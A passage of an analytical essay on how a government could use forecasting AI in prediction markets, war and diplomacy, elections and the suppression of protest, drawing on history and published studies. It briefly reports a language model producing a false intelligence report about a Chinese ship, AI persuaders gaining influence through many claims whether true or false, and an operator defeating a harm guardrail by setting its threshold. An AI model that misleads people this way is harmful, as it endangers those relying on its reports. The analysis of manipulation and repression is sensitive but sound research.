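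A ministry could combine forecasting skill with inside information by giving its system secret files. The ministry would also know about events it was about to cause, such as a raid. Betting on those events would be foolish, because Polymarket publishes every trade under a pseudonym, and the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that fast traders can spot likely insiders and copy them. A foreign intelligence service could spot them too, and no government should risk alerting the target of a raid for a $400,000 profit.

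### How good the public prices are

If market prices are accurate, everyone has access to a good forecast and the ministry's private one is worth less. Crane and Strumpf found that prediction markets did well in the 2024 presidential race. In the final month, markets without tight betting limits had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while three well-known poll-based models did worse, scoring between 0.241 and 0.252. But all these scores depend on one outcome, Trump's victory, which the markets gave a 57% to 60% chance and the models about 50%. In 19 Senate races, Kalshi was barely ahead of the FiveThirtyEight model, with 0.090 against 0.094. In 24 House districts, where traders had bet only $236,000 in total, the model was clearly better.

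The markets did less well in the 2026 midterms. A *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that for most of the campaign they were no better than election forecasts based on polls and similar data. They did better as election day approached and the polls became out of date.

Good Judgment calculated average Brier scores of 0.086 for its superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket across that year's 16 Senate races, assuming that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win in Alaska. Both scores stand, because the state certified her victory on 23 November, with 50.1% of the vote to Dan Sullivan's 45.8% (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*).

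A lead of 0.015 would be valuable if it lasted, but two races account for most of it. In Iowa, where the Democrat won, the superforecasters had given him a 52% chance and Polymarket 43%. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk to about 0.004. In South Carolina, where the Democrat also won, the superforecasters had given her a 30% chance and Polymarket 26%. If she had lost as well, Polymarket would have finished slightly ahead.

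The superforecasters' optimism about Democrats may also have been a single good guess about the national mood. G. Elliott Morris's FiftyPlusOne model was more confident than the markets that Democrats would win the House and the Senate, and it also outscored them, according to his own analysis in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026). In a year when Republicans did unexpectedly well, the same optimism would have hurt both forecasters' scores. To show a lasting edge over Polymarket, Good Judgment would need similar results from several elections, including some that swung toward Republicans.

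Kansas is the more interesting race for traders. On 26 October, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance of winning, while Polymarket gave him 38%. A week later, Polymarket had reached 53%. A trader who acted on the superforecasters' forecast could have bought at 38 cents and sold at 53, a gain of 39% before fees, without waiting for the result. By then, the public price reflected nearly everything Good Judgment's paying subscribers had known a week earlier.

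### Paying for a false price

Prices are less useful to the public if a rich operator can distort them. The ministry might want the neighbour's opposition to look certain to win, to attract donors or discourage the government's supporters. Suppose the true chance is 50% and the ministry tries to hold the price at 60 cents. It loses an average of 10 cents on every contract it buys from better-informed traders. If it buys 100 million contracts, it loses $10 million, which a state could easily afford.

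People have tried to manipulate election markets for as long as the markets have existed. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied election betting on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly and newspapers often accused them of rigging the odds. They also made random trades on a small academic exchange during the 2000 election and studied two large attacks on the TradeSports exchange in 2004. Prices generally returned close to their earlier level soon afterwards, and Rhode and Strumpf found little evidence that anyone could distort them for long.

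Laboratory results are mixed on whether manipulation makes prices less accurate. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus if the price ended up high. They bid more, but the other traders allowed for this and the price was no less accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, explain how manipulation can even help, because a manipulator loses money to informed traders, which gives more people a reason to become informed. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that manipulators with enough money could ruin a laboratory market's forecasts and mislead people who relied on them.

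The findings of the largest field experiment fall between these results. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, pushed prices up or down at random in 817 markets. The effects faded but were still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, more money or an outside source of probabilities.

The 2024 election gives a rough idea of the cost of moving a large market. One trader bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts. Crane and Strumpf found that a Trump victory averaged 59.5 cents on Polymarket in the final month, 2.4 cents more than on Kalshi. They don't estimate how much of that gap the trader caused, and his bets may have raised Kalshi's price too, since the two markets moved together. An economist who had suggested the bets were manipulation withdrew the claim once the trader's identity and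 motive were known. If $30 million moved the price by only two or three points, a presidential market would be a poor target for manipulation. A market on a small country's election, with a few thousand dollars in it, would be much easier to move.

An operator with the best forecasts would also have an advantage that the manipulators in these studies lacked. Manipulated prices recover because other traders know, or can find out, that the prices are wrong. If the ministry had often been right before, traders who recognised its buying might follow it instead of betting against it. It could then mislead them on the one question where it mattered, though this would damage its reputation. Traders with a second forecaster about as good would be much harder to fool.

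Manipulation can do harm even when prices stay accurate. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), experimental participants played managers who could base decisions on a market price. Those who suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it. If an operator became known for trying to rig these markets, everyone else might therefore depend more on private forecasts, including the operator's.

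## What advance knowledge has done for states in war and diplomacy

The ministry's forecast of a border war could be worth more than all its trades. Suppose an enemy will attack in either the north or the south, with even odds, and the government has one reserve force to send. The attack fails if the reserve is in the right place, and otherwise the government loses something worth 100. Without a forecast, its expected loss is 50. A forecaster who names the right place 70% of the time cuts that to 30, and one who is right 90% of the time cuts it to 10.

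| Reserve forces | Expected loss, no forecast | With a 70% accurate forecast | With a 90% accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with the ministry's loan insurance, a forecast is useful only if it changes what its holder does. A government with two reserves can guard both places without the forecast, and a government with none can't act on it.

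Real cases usually fall in between. If a correctly placed reserve can only reduce the loss from 100 to 60, the 90% forecast cuts the expected loss from 80 to 64, so it is worth 16 instead of 40.

### Codebreaking at sea

In June 1941, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began reading the German navy's messages, enciphered on the Enigma machine, almost as fast as the Germans sent them. The Admiralty used this intelligence, codenamed Ultra, to steer convoys around waiting U-boats. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, described the effect in a lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). The shipping sunk by U-boats fell from 282,000 tons a month in the four months to the end of June to 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year.

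Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean in those months, so rerouting doesn't explain the whole fall. Hinsley credits Ultra with that move too, because decrypted Italian messages had helped the British sink so many Axis supply ships that Germany had to respond. He cites a calculation that, allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea, about 350 ships were saved.

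The advantage then vanished for most of 1942, after the U-boats adopted a more complicated Enigma machine. Bletchley broke the new cipher in December, and rerouting worked again until the end of February 1943. By March there were so many U-boats in the Atlantic that convoys had no clear route left, and losses came close to disrupting Britain's supply line. The Admiralty was now in the same position as the government with no reserve. Stronger escorts, with better radar, aircraft carriers and air cover across the middle of the ocean, saved the convoys by driving the U-boats out of the north Atlantic in May. Hinsley thinks Ultra contributed enormously to that victory too, but he gives it sole credit only for the rerouting.

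The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is closer to the example with one reserve. American codebreakers worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway, a small Pacific island base, and Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his three available aircraft carriers to wait nearby. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one. Fulford (2003), in *Reviving the old one-man spy game*, credits codebreaking with leading to the victory, which offset Japan's advantage in carriers and aircraft.

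But the codebreakers only got Nimitz's ships to the right place. The historian Raymond Carr points out that the Battle of Midway could have gone either way, since three of the Japanese carriers were destroyed within five minutes. He also thinks America would have won the war eventually because of its much greater resources, so Midway brought victory sooner.

### A battle lost despite full warning

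In May 1941, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park decrypted the full German plan for an airborne invasion of Crete early enough to warn the island's defenders. Germany still took the island, but the historian Harry Hinsley judged that the warning made German losses so heavy that the victory was hardly worth winning.

Bletchley's staff were angry at the time because they believed the army had misused their work. In a 1993 talk at Cambridge, Hinsley said they had possibly been wrong. The defenders were short of heavy weapons and radios, and the last British fighters had left the island the day before the attack. The military historian John Keegan, whom Carr quotes, attributed the outcome to the "almost mindless courage" of the German soldiers. On either account, the garrison was like the reserve that can only reduce the loss. Knowing the plan helped it inflict thousands of German casualties,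 but Germany still took the island.

### Warnings that leaders did not believe

Stalin received dozens of warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Some came from his own spies in Berlin and Tokyo, and one came from Churchill. Five days before the attack, a Soviet source in the German air force's headquarters reported that preparations were complete. Stalin replied with an obscenity and called the source a "disinformer".

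Stalin had reasons to doubt the warnings of a German attack. Churchill obviously wanted the Soviet Union in the war, and German agents were spreading rumours that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before he attacked. Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) that this deception worked because it gave Stalin a clear, plausible story in which he would still have time to negotiate. The Soviet air force lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day of the invasion, many of them on the ground. Historians mostly blame Stalin for this rather than his spies, though they disagree about how much better an alerted Red Army would have done.

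Israel's leaders made a similar mistake in 1973. They could see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing, and King Hussein of Jordan had warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, in September. But military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had weapons that could reach Israel's air bases, and that Syria wouldn't fight alone. Egypt encouraged this belief by holding repeated exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel's analysts called the probability of war low until the last day.

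On the night before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official spying for Israel, told the head of Mossad that war would begin the next day. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large mobilisation a few hours before the attack but rejected a pre-emptive strike, partly to keep American support. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. The Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues in *The Angel* (2016) that even this very late warning helped save the Golan Heights.

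A calibrated probability might have helped Israel more than the word "low" did. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance of war, then sees a troop movement that is ten times as likely before a real attack as before an exercise. The chance rises to about 17%. That still sounds low, but it justifies mobilising if a needless mobilisation would do less than a sixth of the harm that a timely one would prevent.

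The American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 were accurate and unusually public. In November 2021, President Biden sent the director of the CIA to Moscow to tell the Kremlin that the United States knew about its plans. In December, American officials told reporters that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. France and Germany doubted that Russia would invade, and President Zelensky complained that talk of war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy.

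American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine did not deter Putin. Analysts generally credit them with making it harder for Russia to invent a pretext and with giving Western governments time to prepare sanctions and send weapons. Ukraine's air force moved many aircraft and air defences shortly before the first missiles arrived. But the American officials who correctly predicted the invasion misjudged how the war would go, thinking Kyiv might fall within days. A government that believed only their forecast about Kyiv might have decided that weapons for Ukraine were a waste of money.

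### Hinsley and Keegan

Hinsley estimated in 1993 that Ultra shortened the war in Europe, the Atlantic and the Mediterranean "by not less than two years and probably by four years". Going campaign by campaign, he argued that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, delaying the reopening of the Mediterranean by at least a year, and U-boats would have sunk far more ships. Together, these setbacks would have postponed the Normandy landings from 1944 to 1946 at the earliest, and the Germans would have used the time to finish their coastal defences and build more tanks.

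The four-year figure is doubtful because each step depends on the previous one, and the Allies would have changed their plans as things went wrong. The United States also had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945, and when an audience member raised this, Hinsley agreed that it would quite likely have been used on Germany. In private he seems to have been more cautious. *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* (Langhorne, 2017) reports his view as certainly one year and perhaps as much as two.

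Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that people greatly overrate foreknowledge. He wrote that "in combat, willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge" and that force decides wars. Michael Warner, who reviewed the book for the CIA's journal, replied that he could think of no working historian of intelligence who claimed it was more than a secondary factor. He objected instead that Keegan had considered only generals and admirals, and had left out the intelligence that helps national leaders decide whether to fight.

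A reviewer for the Hoover Institution thought Keegan's own cases supported the opposite conclusion. In the American Civil War, Stonewall Jackson held off a much larger army for as long as he knew the ground better, and lost when that advantage ended. The reviewer also objected to Keegan's method, because every battle has many causes and a historian who asks whether one of them was decisive will nearly always say no. Modern weapons have also made information more valuable. Fifty years before the review, a tank had at best a 20% chance of destroying another with one shot. By the time of the review, the chance was about 90%, provided the crew knew where the target was.

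Hinsley and Keegan disagree less than it seems. Hinsley said the Allies would have won without Ultra, because America, Britain and the Soviet Union together were so much stronger than Germany. He also thought Ultra mattered less at El Alamein than Britain's advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. On both men's evidence, foreknowledge helped strong states win sooner but did little to make weak states strong. If forecasting AI works the same way, it is more likely to increase a powerful state's lead than to give a small state control over its neighbours.

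### Reading messages and forecasting

Most of these successes came from stolen information, which a forecasting AI that works from public sources would not have. Anyone who reads a U-boat commander's orders learns where he is going, because somebody has already decided. The blog post *Military intelligence* (2007) quotes Keegan, who thought quickly broken ciphers were so valuable because they provide high-quality intelligence "in real time". A forecaster without the orders has to infer the decision from evidence such as troop movements, speeches and past behaviour.

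States that broke enemy codes still sometimes had to guess. Before Rommel attacked at Gazala in May 1942, the British knew from Ultra a month ahead that he was coming but learned nothing about his plan, and they lost badly.

AI could narrow the gap between the two. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026) draws on interviews with senior figures in American national security, most of them former officials. The paper comes from OpenAI, so it is a company's view of official thinking. It suggests that AI might learn to infer "social secrets", such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from information that nobody protected. In the extreme case, AI could approximate a private discussion without any spy or leak. But the paper lists whether AI can forecast behaviour as an open question, and none of the interviewees felt confident predicting AI's effects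 on security.

### Forecasters against intelligence analysts

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the best amateur forecasters in a government research project were about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to secret information. People have often cited this as proof that superforecasters beat spies by 30%.

The available data don't show that. Seth Goldstein, who managed the project, and his colleagues compared forecasts from the Good Judgment Project with those from a prediction market open only to American intelligence analysts. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, say that this method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and that nobody has compared superforecasters alone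 with the analysts. They don't know where Ignatius got his figure. When his column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had been settled.

Much of the margin came from how the project combined the forecasts. The winning method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the consultancy Arb, found that the volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did clearly worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team also picked the best method after seeing the results, though several other methods came within 2% of it.

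Volunteers with a newspaper and an internet connection could still match analysts who read intercepted messages. This may be because secrets added little on these particular questions, or because the analysts were forecasting outside their own subjects. If the volunteers did well mainly because of how their forecasts were combined, a rival government could copy that method without building any AI.

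A later study compared the analysts' market with ordinary intelligence reports, which rarely give numbers. Five analysts read the reports between them and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied, and the market turned out to be more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and found that the result might say more about the five readers than about the reports:

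| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' prediction market | 0.188 |
| The five readers' own forecasts, before they read the reports | 0.194 |
| Their estimates of what the reports implied | 0.252 |

Working alone, the readers were about as accurate as the market. They were less accurate when they had to turn someone else's prose into a probability, and those who were poor forecasters themselves also made the reports seem inaccurate. Mandel concluded that the comparison neither confirmed nor ruled out an advantage for the market. A minister who reads that war is "likely" has to interpret the word just as the five readers did, but wouldn't need to if a system gave a probability such as 60%.

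### Systems that forecast conflict

Researchers have been building computer systems to forecast wars for years. The best-known public one is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which predicts deaths from armed conflict in each country and in each square of a map grid. It mostly forecasts that violence will continue where it already is. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. Its map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. The paper's own model predicted that many deaths in eight squares, although researchers proposing a new model have an incentive to choose an example that suits it.

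A forecast that existing violence will continue is usually a good guess. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), 77 countries had at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025, and Ukraine had by far the most, with 57,166. Ukraine and the next five countries, including Sudan and Mexico, were all violent before that year began. A system can therefore score well without predicting any new wars, the forecasts a foreign ministry would most like to have.

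The field also has little experience with calibrated probabilities. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) asked research teams to give a probability for each of a range of possible death tolls, and described this as new to conflict forecasting.

Newer AI systems may do better. *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?* (Bedő, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that on 19 February 2026 a system called Vico gave an 89% chance that the United States would attack Iran by the end of March. The attack came nine days later, but one success can't show whether Vico is well calibrated.

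Governments can buy forecasting systems instead of building them. Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026) reports that in late October the American firm Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, an AI tool that assesses a country's risk of conflict and protests. If the best tools are for sale, neighbouring governments can buy them too.

### When private knowledge leads to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose the ministry's country and a neighbour both claim a territory worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, and both believe the ministry's country has a 60% chance of winning. If they fight, the ministry's country can expect 60 − 10 = 50 and the neighbour 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the ministry's country between 50 and 70 is therefore better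 for both than war.

Now suppose the ministry's system finds a weakness in the neighbour's defences and secretly raises the chance of victory to 90%. The ministry's side now expects 80 from fighting, but the neighbour still believes in 60% and won't give up more than 70, so no deal satisfies both. The ministry could announce its forecast, but the neighbour would suspect a bluff, because any government wants its rivals to think it is strong. If the ministry proved its claim by revealing the weakness, the neighbour would repair it. Fearon argued that rational states can go to war because they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

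If both governments trusted the same forecaster and it gave them both a forecast of 90%, they could make a deal. The neighbour would expect to gain nothing from a war and might give up between 80 and 100. Shared forecasts could prevent the war this way, but the weaker side could still lose most of the territory.

A forecast that only one side has can sometimes make war less likely. Suppose both sides agree on the 60%, but the ministry doesn't know whether war would cost the neighbour 10 or 40, and thinks each equally likely. The neighbour would give up 70 in the first case and 100 in the second. If the ministry's side demands 70, it gets 70. If it demands 100, it has an even chance of getting everything and an even chance of a war worth 50, for an average of 75. It therefore demands 100, and war breaks out half the time. If its system could predict the neighbour's true costs, it would demand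 exactly what the neighbour would accept, getting 85 on average with no war. In this way, a forecasting AI could shift wealth and territory towards its operator for years without a war.

Shared forecasts can also cause wars. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't always trust each other's promises. If both governments agree that the neighbour will be much stronger in ten years, the ministry's side may attack now, because the neighbour can't credibly promise to be generous later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, warning that states that fear a rival's lead could be tempted to sabotage its AI projects or attack its data centres. The paper is about AI far more powerful than a forecaster, but a government might react the same way if it believed its rival could foresee its every move.

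Pruet and colleagues warn that governments that understand their surroundings poorly may strike first out of fear, or miss a real threat. They also warn that a good understanding can make governments adventurous, because they are confident of winning.

Confidence is more dangerous when the information is false. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN story that an American special operations analyst used a language model that spring to write an intelligence report about a Chinese ship. The report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept it.

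### How opponents respond

An enemy who knows about the ministry's system can choose between north and south by tossing a coin. However closely the ministry studies the enemy's habits, it can then predict the place correctly only half the time, and its expected loss goes back to 50. A spy who reads the order after the toss still knows the place, which is another reason why stolen messages are more valuable than forecasts. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, worried that AI would help enemies find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". Randomising removes such patterns, but it is practical only if both routes are about equally good, and it can't hide preparations as large as Russia's in 2021.

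Deception can make a forecasting system less accurate than a coin toss. Suppose the ministry's system is right 90% of the time without interference, but wrong 90% of the time when the enemy plants false evidence. If the enemy does this before one attack in four, the system's overall accuracy falls to 70%, and its value to the ministry is halved, from 40 to 20. A clever enemy would save the deception for the most important attack, and the system's good record on earlier questions would make the ministry more likely to believe the false forecast.

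According to Hinsley, the British caught every German spy who arrived in Britain because Bletchley could read the German secret service's messages. They used some of the spies to send false reports, then read the Germans' messages to see whether the reports were believed. An enemy that could buy the same forecasting model a government uses could similarly test its false evidence in advance. AI may also make such evidence easier to produce. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions.

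Pruet and colleagues describe another kind of trap, in which a move looks good for the first few steps and turns out badly later. A side that can plan further ahead can set traps its opponent can't see. A system that forecast only the next month accurately might lead the ministry into one.

The operator also has to hide its advantage, because an enemy that learns of it can change its behaviour. Before the British sank an Axis supply ship they had found through Ultra, they arranged for an aircraft or submarine to sight it and send a signal that the enemy would intercept. In his 1993 talk, Hinsley said that the Germans and Italians therefore believed Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25. In the Atlantic, where convoys kept avoiding U-boats, the British spread stories about a miraculous radar. The Germans investigated whether Enigma was safe and blamed the radar.

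These precautions worked throughout the war, but they limited how freely the British could use what they knew. The ministry might have to take similar precautions, and sometimes accept a loss it had foreseen to keep its enemies from learning how much it could predict.

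## Predicting voters and dissent

An enemy army can frustrate the ministry's forecasts by choosing its moves at random, but citizens rarely know that anyone is forecasting their behavior. A government with the same system could ask who will win the next election, how a particular woman in a marginal district will vote, and what would change her mind. It could also ask which students will join a march in May and which army officers might side with them.

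Knowing who will win an election changes little by itself, though the operator can profit by betting. It helps a party decide where to campaign and a government decide when, or whether, to hold the vote. Poland's communist leaders allowed partly free elections in June 1989, and the opposition movement Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. With a better forecast, they might have offered less. Predicting how individuals will vote helps a campaign only if it can reach and influence them. Predicting who will protest or defect mostly helps those who can send police or hand out jobs.

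In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use Scientist AI, the system they propose, to write tailored propaganda, or to model how voters behave and how the media affect them, and so find the best strategies for "suppressing opposition or destabilizing governance". Their remedy is a guardrail, a copy of the system that estimates how likely an answer is to do harm and blocks it above a set threshold. This might stop an ordinary customer, but it offers little protection against an operator who sets the threshold. The researchers also say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

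A forecast can influence the election it is about, as when a prediction of defeat drives away a party's donors. One proposed solution is to ask for the probability in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or can't affect events. This stops the system from steering the result through its own answers, but the operator can still steer the result by publishing only the forecasts that help their preferred side.

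### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American campaigns, made the best-known attempt to win elections by making predictions about individual voters. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the company's computers, reconstructed its methods and described them in a final letter to Parliament (ICO 2020).

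About 300,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz, which also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge academic who made the quiz, used people's "likes" to estimate their personality traits. His company matched these estimates, by name, date of birth and location, to about 30 million American voters. Cambridge Analytica added voter files and consumer records, scored each person for partisanship and other traits, and grouped similar people for advertising.

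The regulator found nothing in this that other data scientists couldn't do. The company mostly used free, standard software and bought much of its data from brokers who would also sell to its competitors. Its models had some success with the people whose data trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that staff doubted the results and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

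These findings concern prediction and don't show whether any advert changed a vote. The regulator couldn't establish which campaigns had used which of Kogan's data. A modern forecasting AI would probably predict voters' traits better, but a campaign would still have to find people whose minds it could change.

### How much campaigns can move voters

There may be very few voters whom a campaign can persuade. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Campaigns contacted some voters and not others, and researchers compared how the two groups voted or said they would vote. In the existing experiments, contact in the two months before a general election moved support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's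 best guess is that a campaign wins over about one voter in 800. The new experiments, mostly on door-to-door canvassing, also found an average effect of about zero.

Campaigns did better on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. The average effect there was 3.2 points. Contact many months before a general election also seemed to work at first, but the effect faded before voting began.

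The exception most relevant to forecasting comes from Working America, the canvassing organisation that took part in the new experiments. It ran trials early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. That difference directly measures how much it can help a campaign to predict who is persuadable. But the method found persuadable groups only in some elections, and even at that rate, an extra 10,000 votes would take about 180,000 conversations. A forecasting AI could perhaps replace the early trials, but the campaign would still need the canvassers.

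A forecasting AI might also replace trials of political adverts. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. According to a summary by PoliSciData, common theories of advertising were poor at predicting which adverts would work, so campaigns that could afford to test them had an advantage. A forecaster that could predict the test results would strengthen the richest campaign if no other campaign had it, but would help poorer ones catch up if it were cheap and on general sale.

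### Tailoring the message

Campaigns can also choose different messages for different people. In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues showed more than 23,000 Americans video adverts about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and trained a model to predict which advert would work on whom. They tested the model's choices on over 5,000 other people. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* reports that choosing the advert by one trait, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advert. Using up to four traits added nothing. In a second experiment, reported by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers targeted people with different issues and found no advantage over showing everyone one well-tested advert. Party affiliation is easy to find out, so an operator with a detailed psychological forecast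 of every voter might gain little over a rival who knows only which party each voter supports.

Studies of AI-written political messages have mostly not found that tailoring makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's politics and demographics were no more persuasive than its best general message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but tailoring them didn't demonstrably help.

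*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found a small benefit from matching adverts to personality, equivalent to persuading about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But that figure depends on people's ratings of how persuasive the adverts were. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such ratings rarely match the change in people's views.

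The largest experiments used conversations instead of single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The most advanced models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the models information about the participant, such as age, party and earlier opinions, added only 0.43 points on average.

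The researchers in that study also trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open-source models but only about 0.6 to that of the commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too similar to leave much choice. So predicting a person's reactions helps a persuader, but in these experiments it helped much less than having a good chatbot.

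### Persuasion without much prediction

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with amateurs, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved people's political attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it said. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation when unrestricted, compared with 12 when restricted, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. An operator who wanted to win such arguments would need a model that makes many claims quickly, whether or not they are true, more than one that forecasts well.

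Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The prompts and models that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Predicting who those supporters are would therefore be useful to a campaign, although it probably already has many of them on its mailing list.

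Participants in these studies were paid to talk to a chatbot, which few voters would otherwise choose to do. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and campaign videos on 10,417 people and found the two about equally persuasive. After accounting for the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The chatbots were models from 2024 and early 2025, so the saving may be larger now. Campaigns can buy television audiences of millions, but nobody sells chatbot conversations on that scale. A government that controlled the country's main messaging app could find an audience much more easily.

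### Predicting protest

The evidence that AI can help a ruler suppress dissent comes mainly from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. The paper found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest and helped Chinese AI companies innovate. MIT News describes this as a cycle, in which better products then help the government quell more dissent.

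This is good evidence that AI can strengthen a ruler, but facial recognition identifies people and doesn't forecast what they will do. Someone who expects a camera to recognise them at a march may stay home even if no one predicted they would go.

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) is closer to predicting individuals. Xu argued that a ruler who doesn't know who his opponents are has to keep everybody fairly content, for example by paying for public services. With digital surveillance, he can identify whom to arrest and spend less on everyone else. Data from China fit this argument: as digital surveillance expanded, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. If Xu is right, better information about individuals makes life worse even for people who never protest, because the government spends less on keeping them content.

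Predicting the protest itself is harder. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains why. Imagine a hundred people in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, another will join if one person is already rioting, another if two are, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person starts, the others follow in turn, and all hundred riot. But if the person who would have followed one rioter needs to see two, the first person riots alone. A forecaster who understood ninety-nine of these people perfectly and was slightly wrong about the other could therefore predict that all hundred would riot when only one would.

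Police don't need to predict the size of the riot, though. If they can identify the person who would start it and detain them that morning, the riot doesn't happen. Detaining one person is less likely to stop a real crowd, because several people are usually willing to go first. Still, a forecast may be good enough for choosing whom to arrest even if it can't predict whether a government will fall.

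### Why rulers gain more than challengers

Suppose a city of ten million people contains 1,000 protest organisers, and a system flags 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. Its list has about 100,900 people on it, of whom 900 are organisers. A government that has to justify each arrest in court can do little with a list that is wrong more than 99% of the time. The list is most useful to a ruler who isn't constrained by courts and doesn't mind punishing innocent people, because he can ban everyone on it from travelling to the capital and so keep 90% of the organisers away. The ban also gives about 100,000 harmless people a reason to resent him, which may weaken him later.

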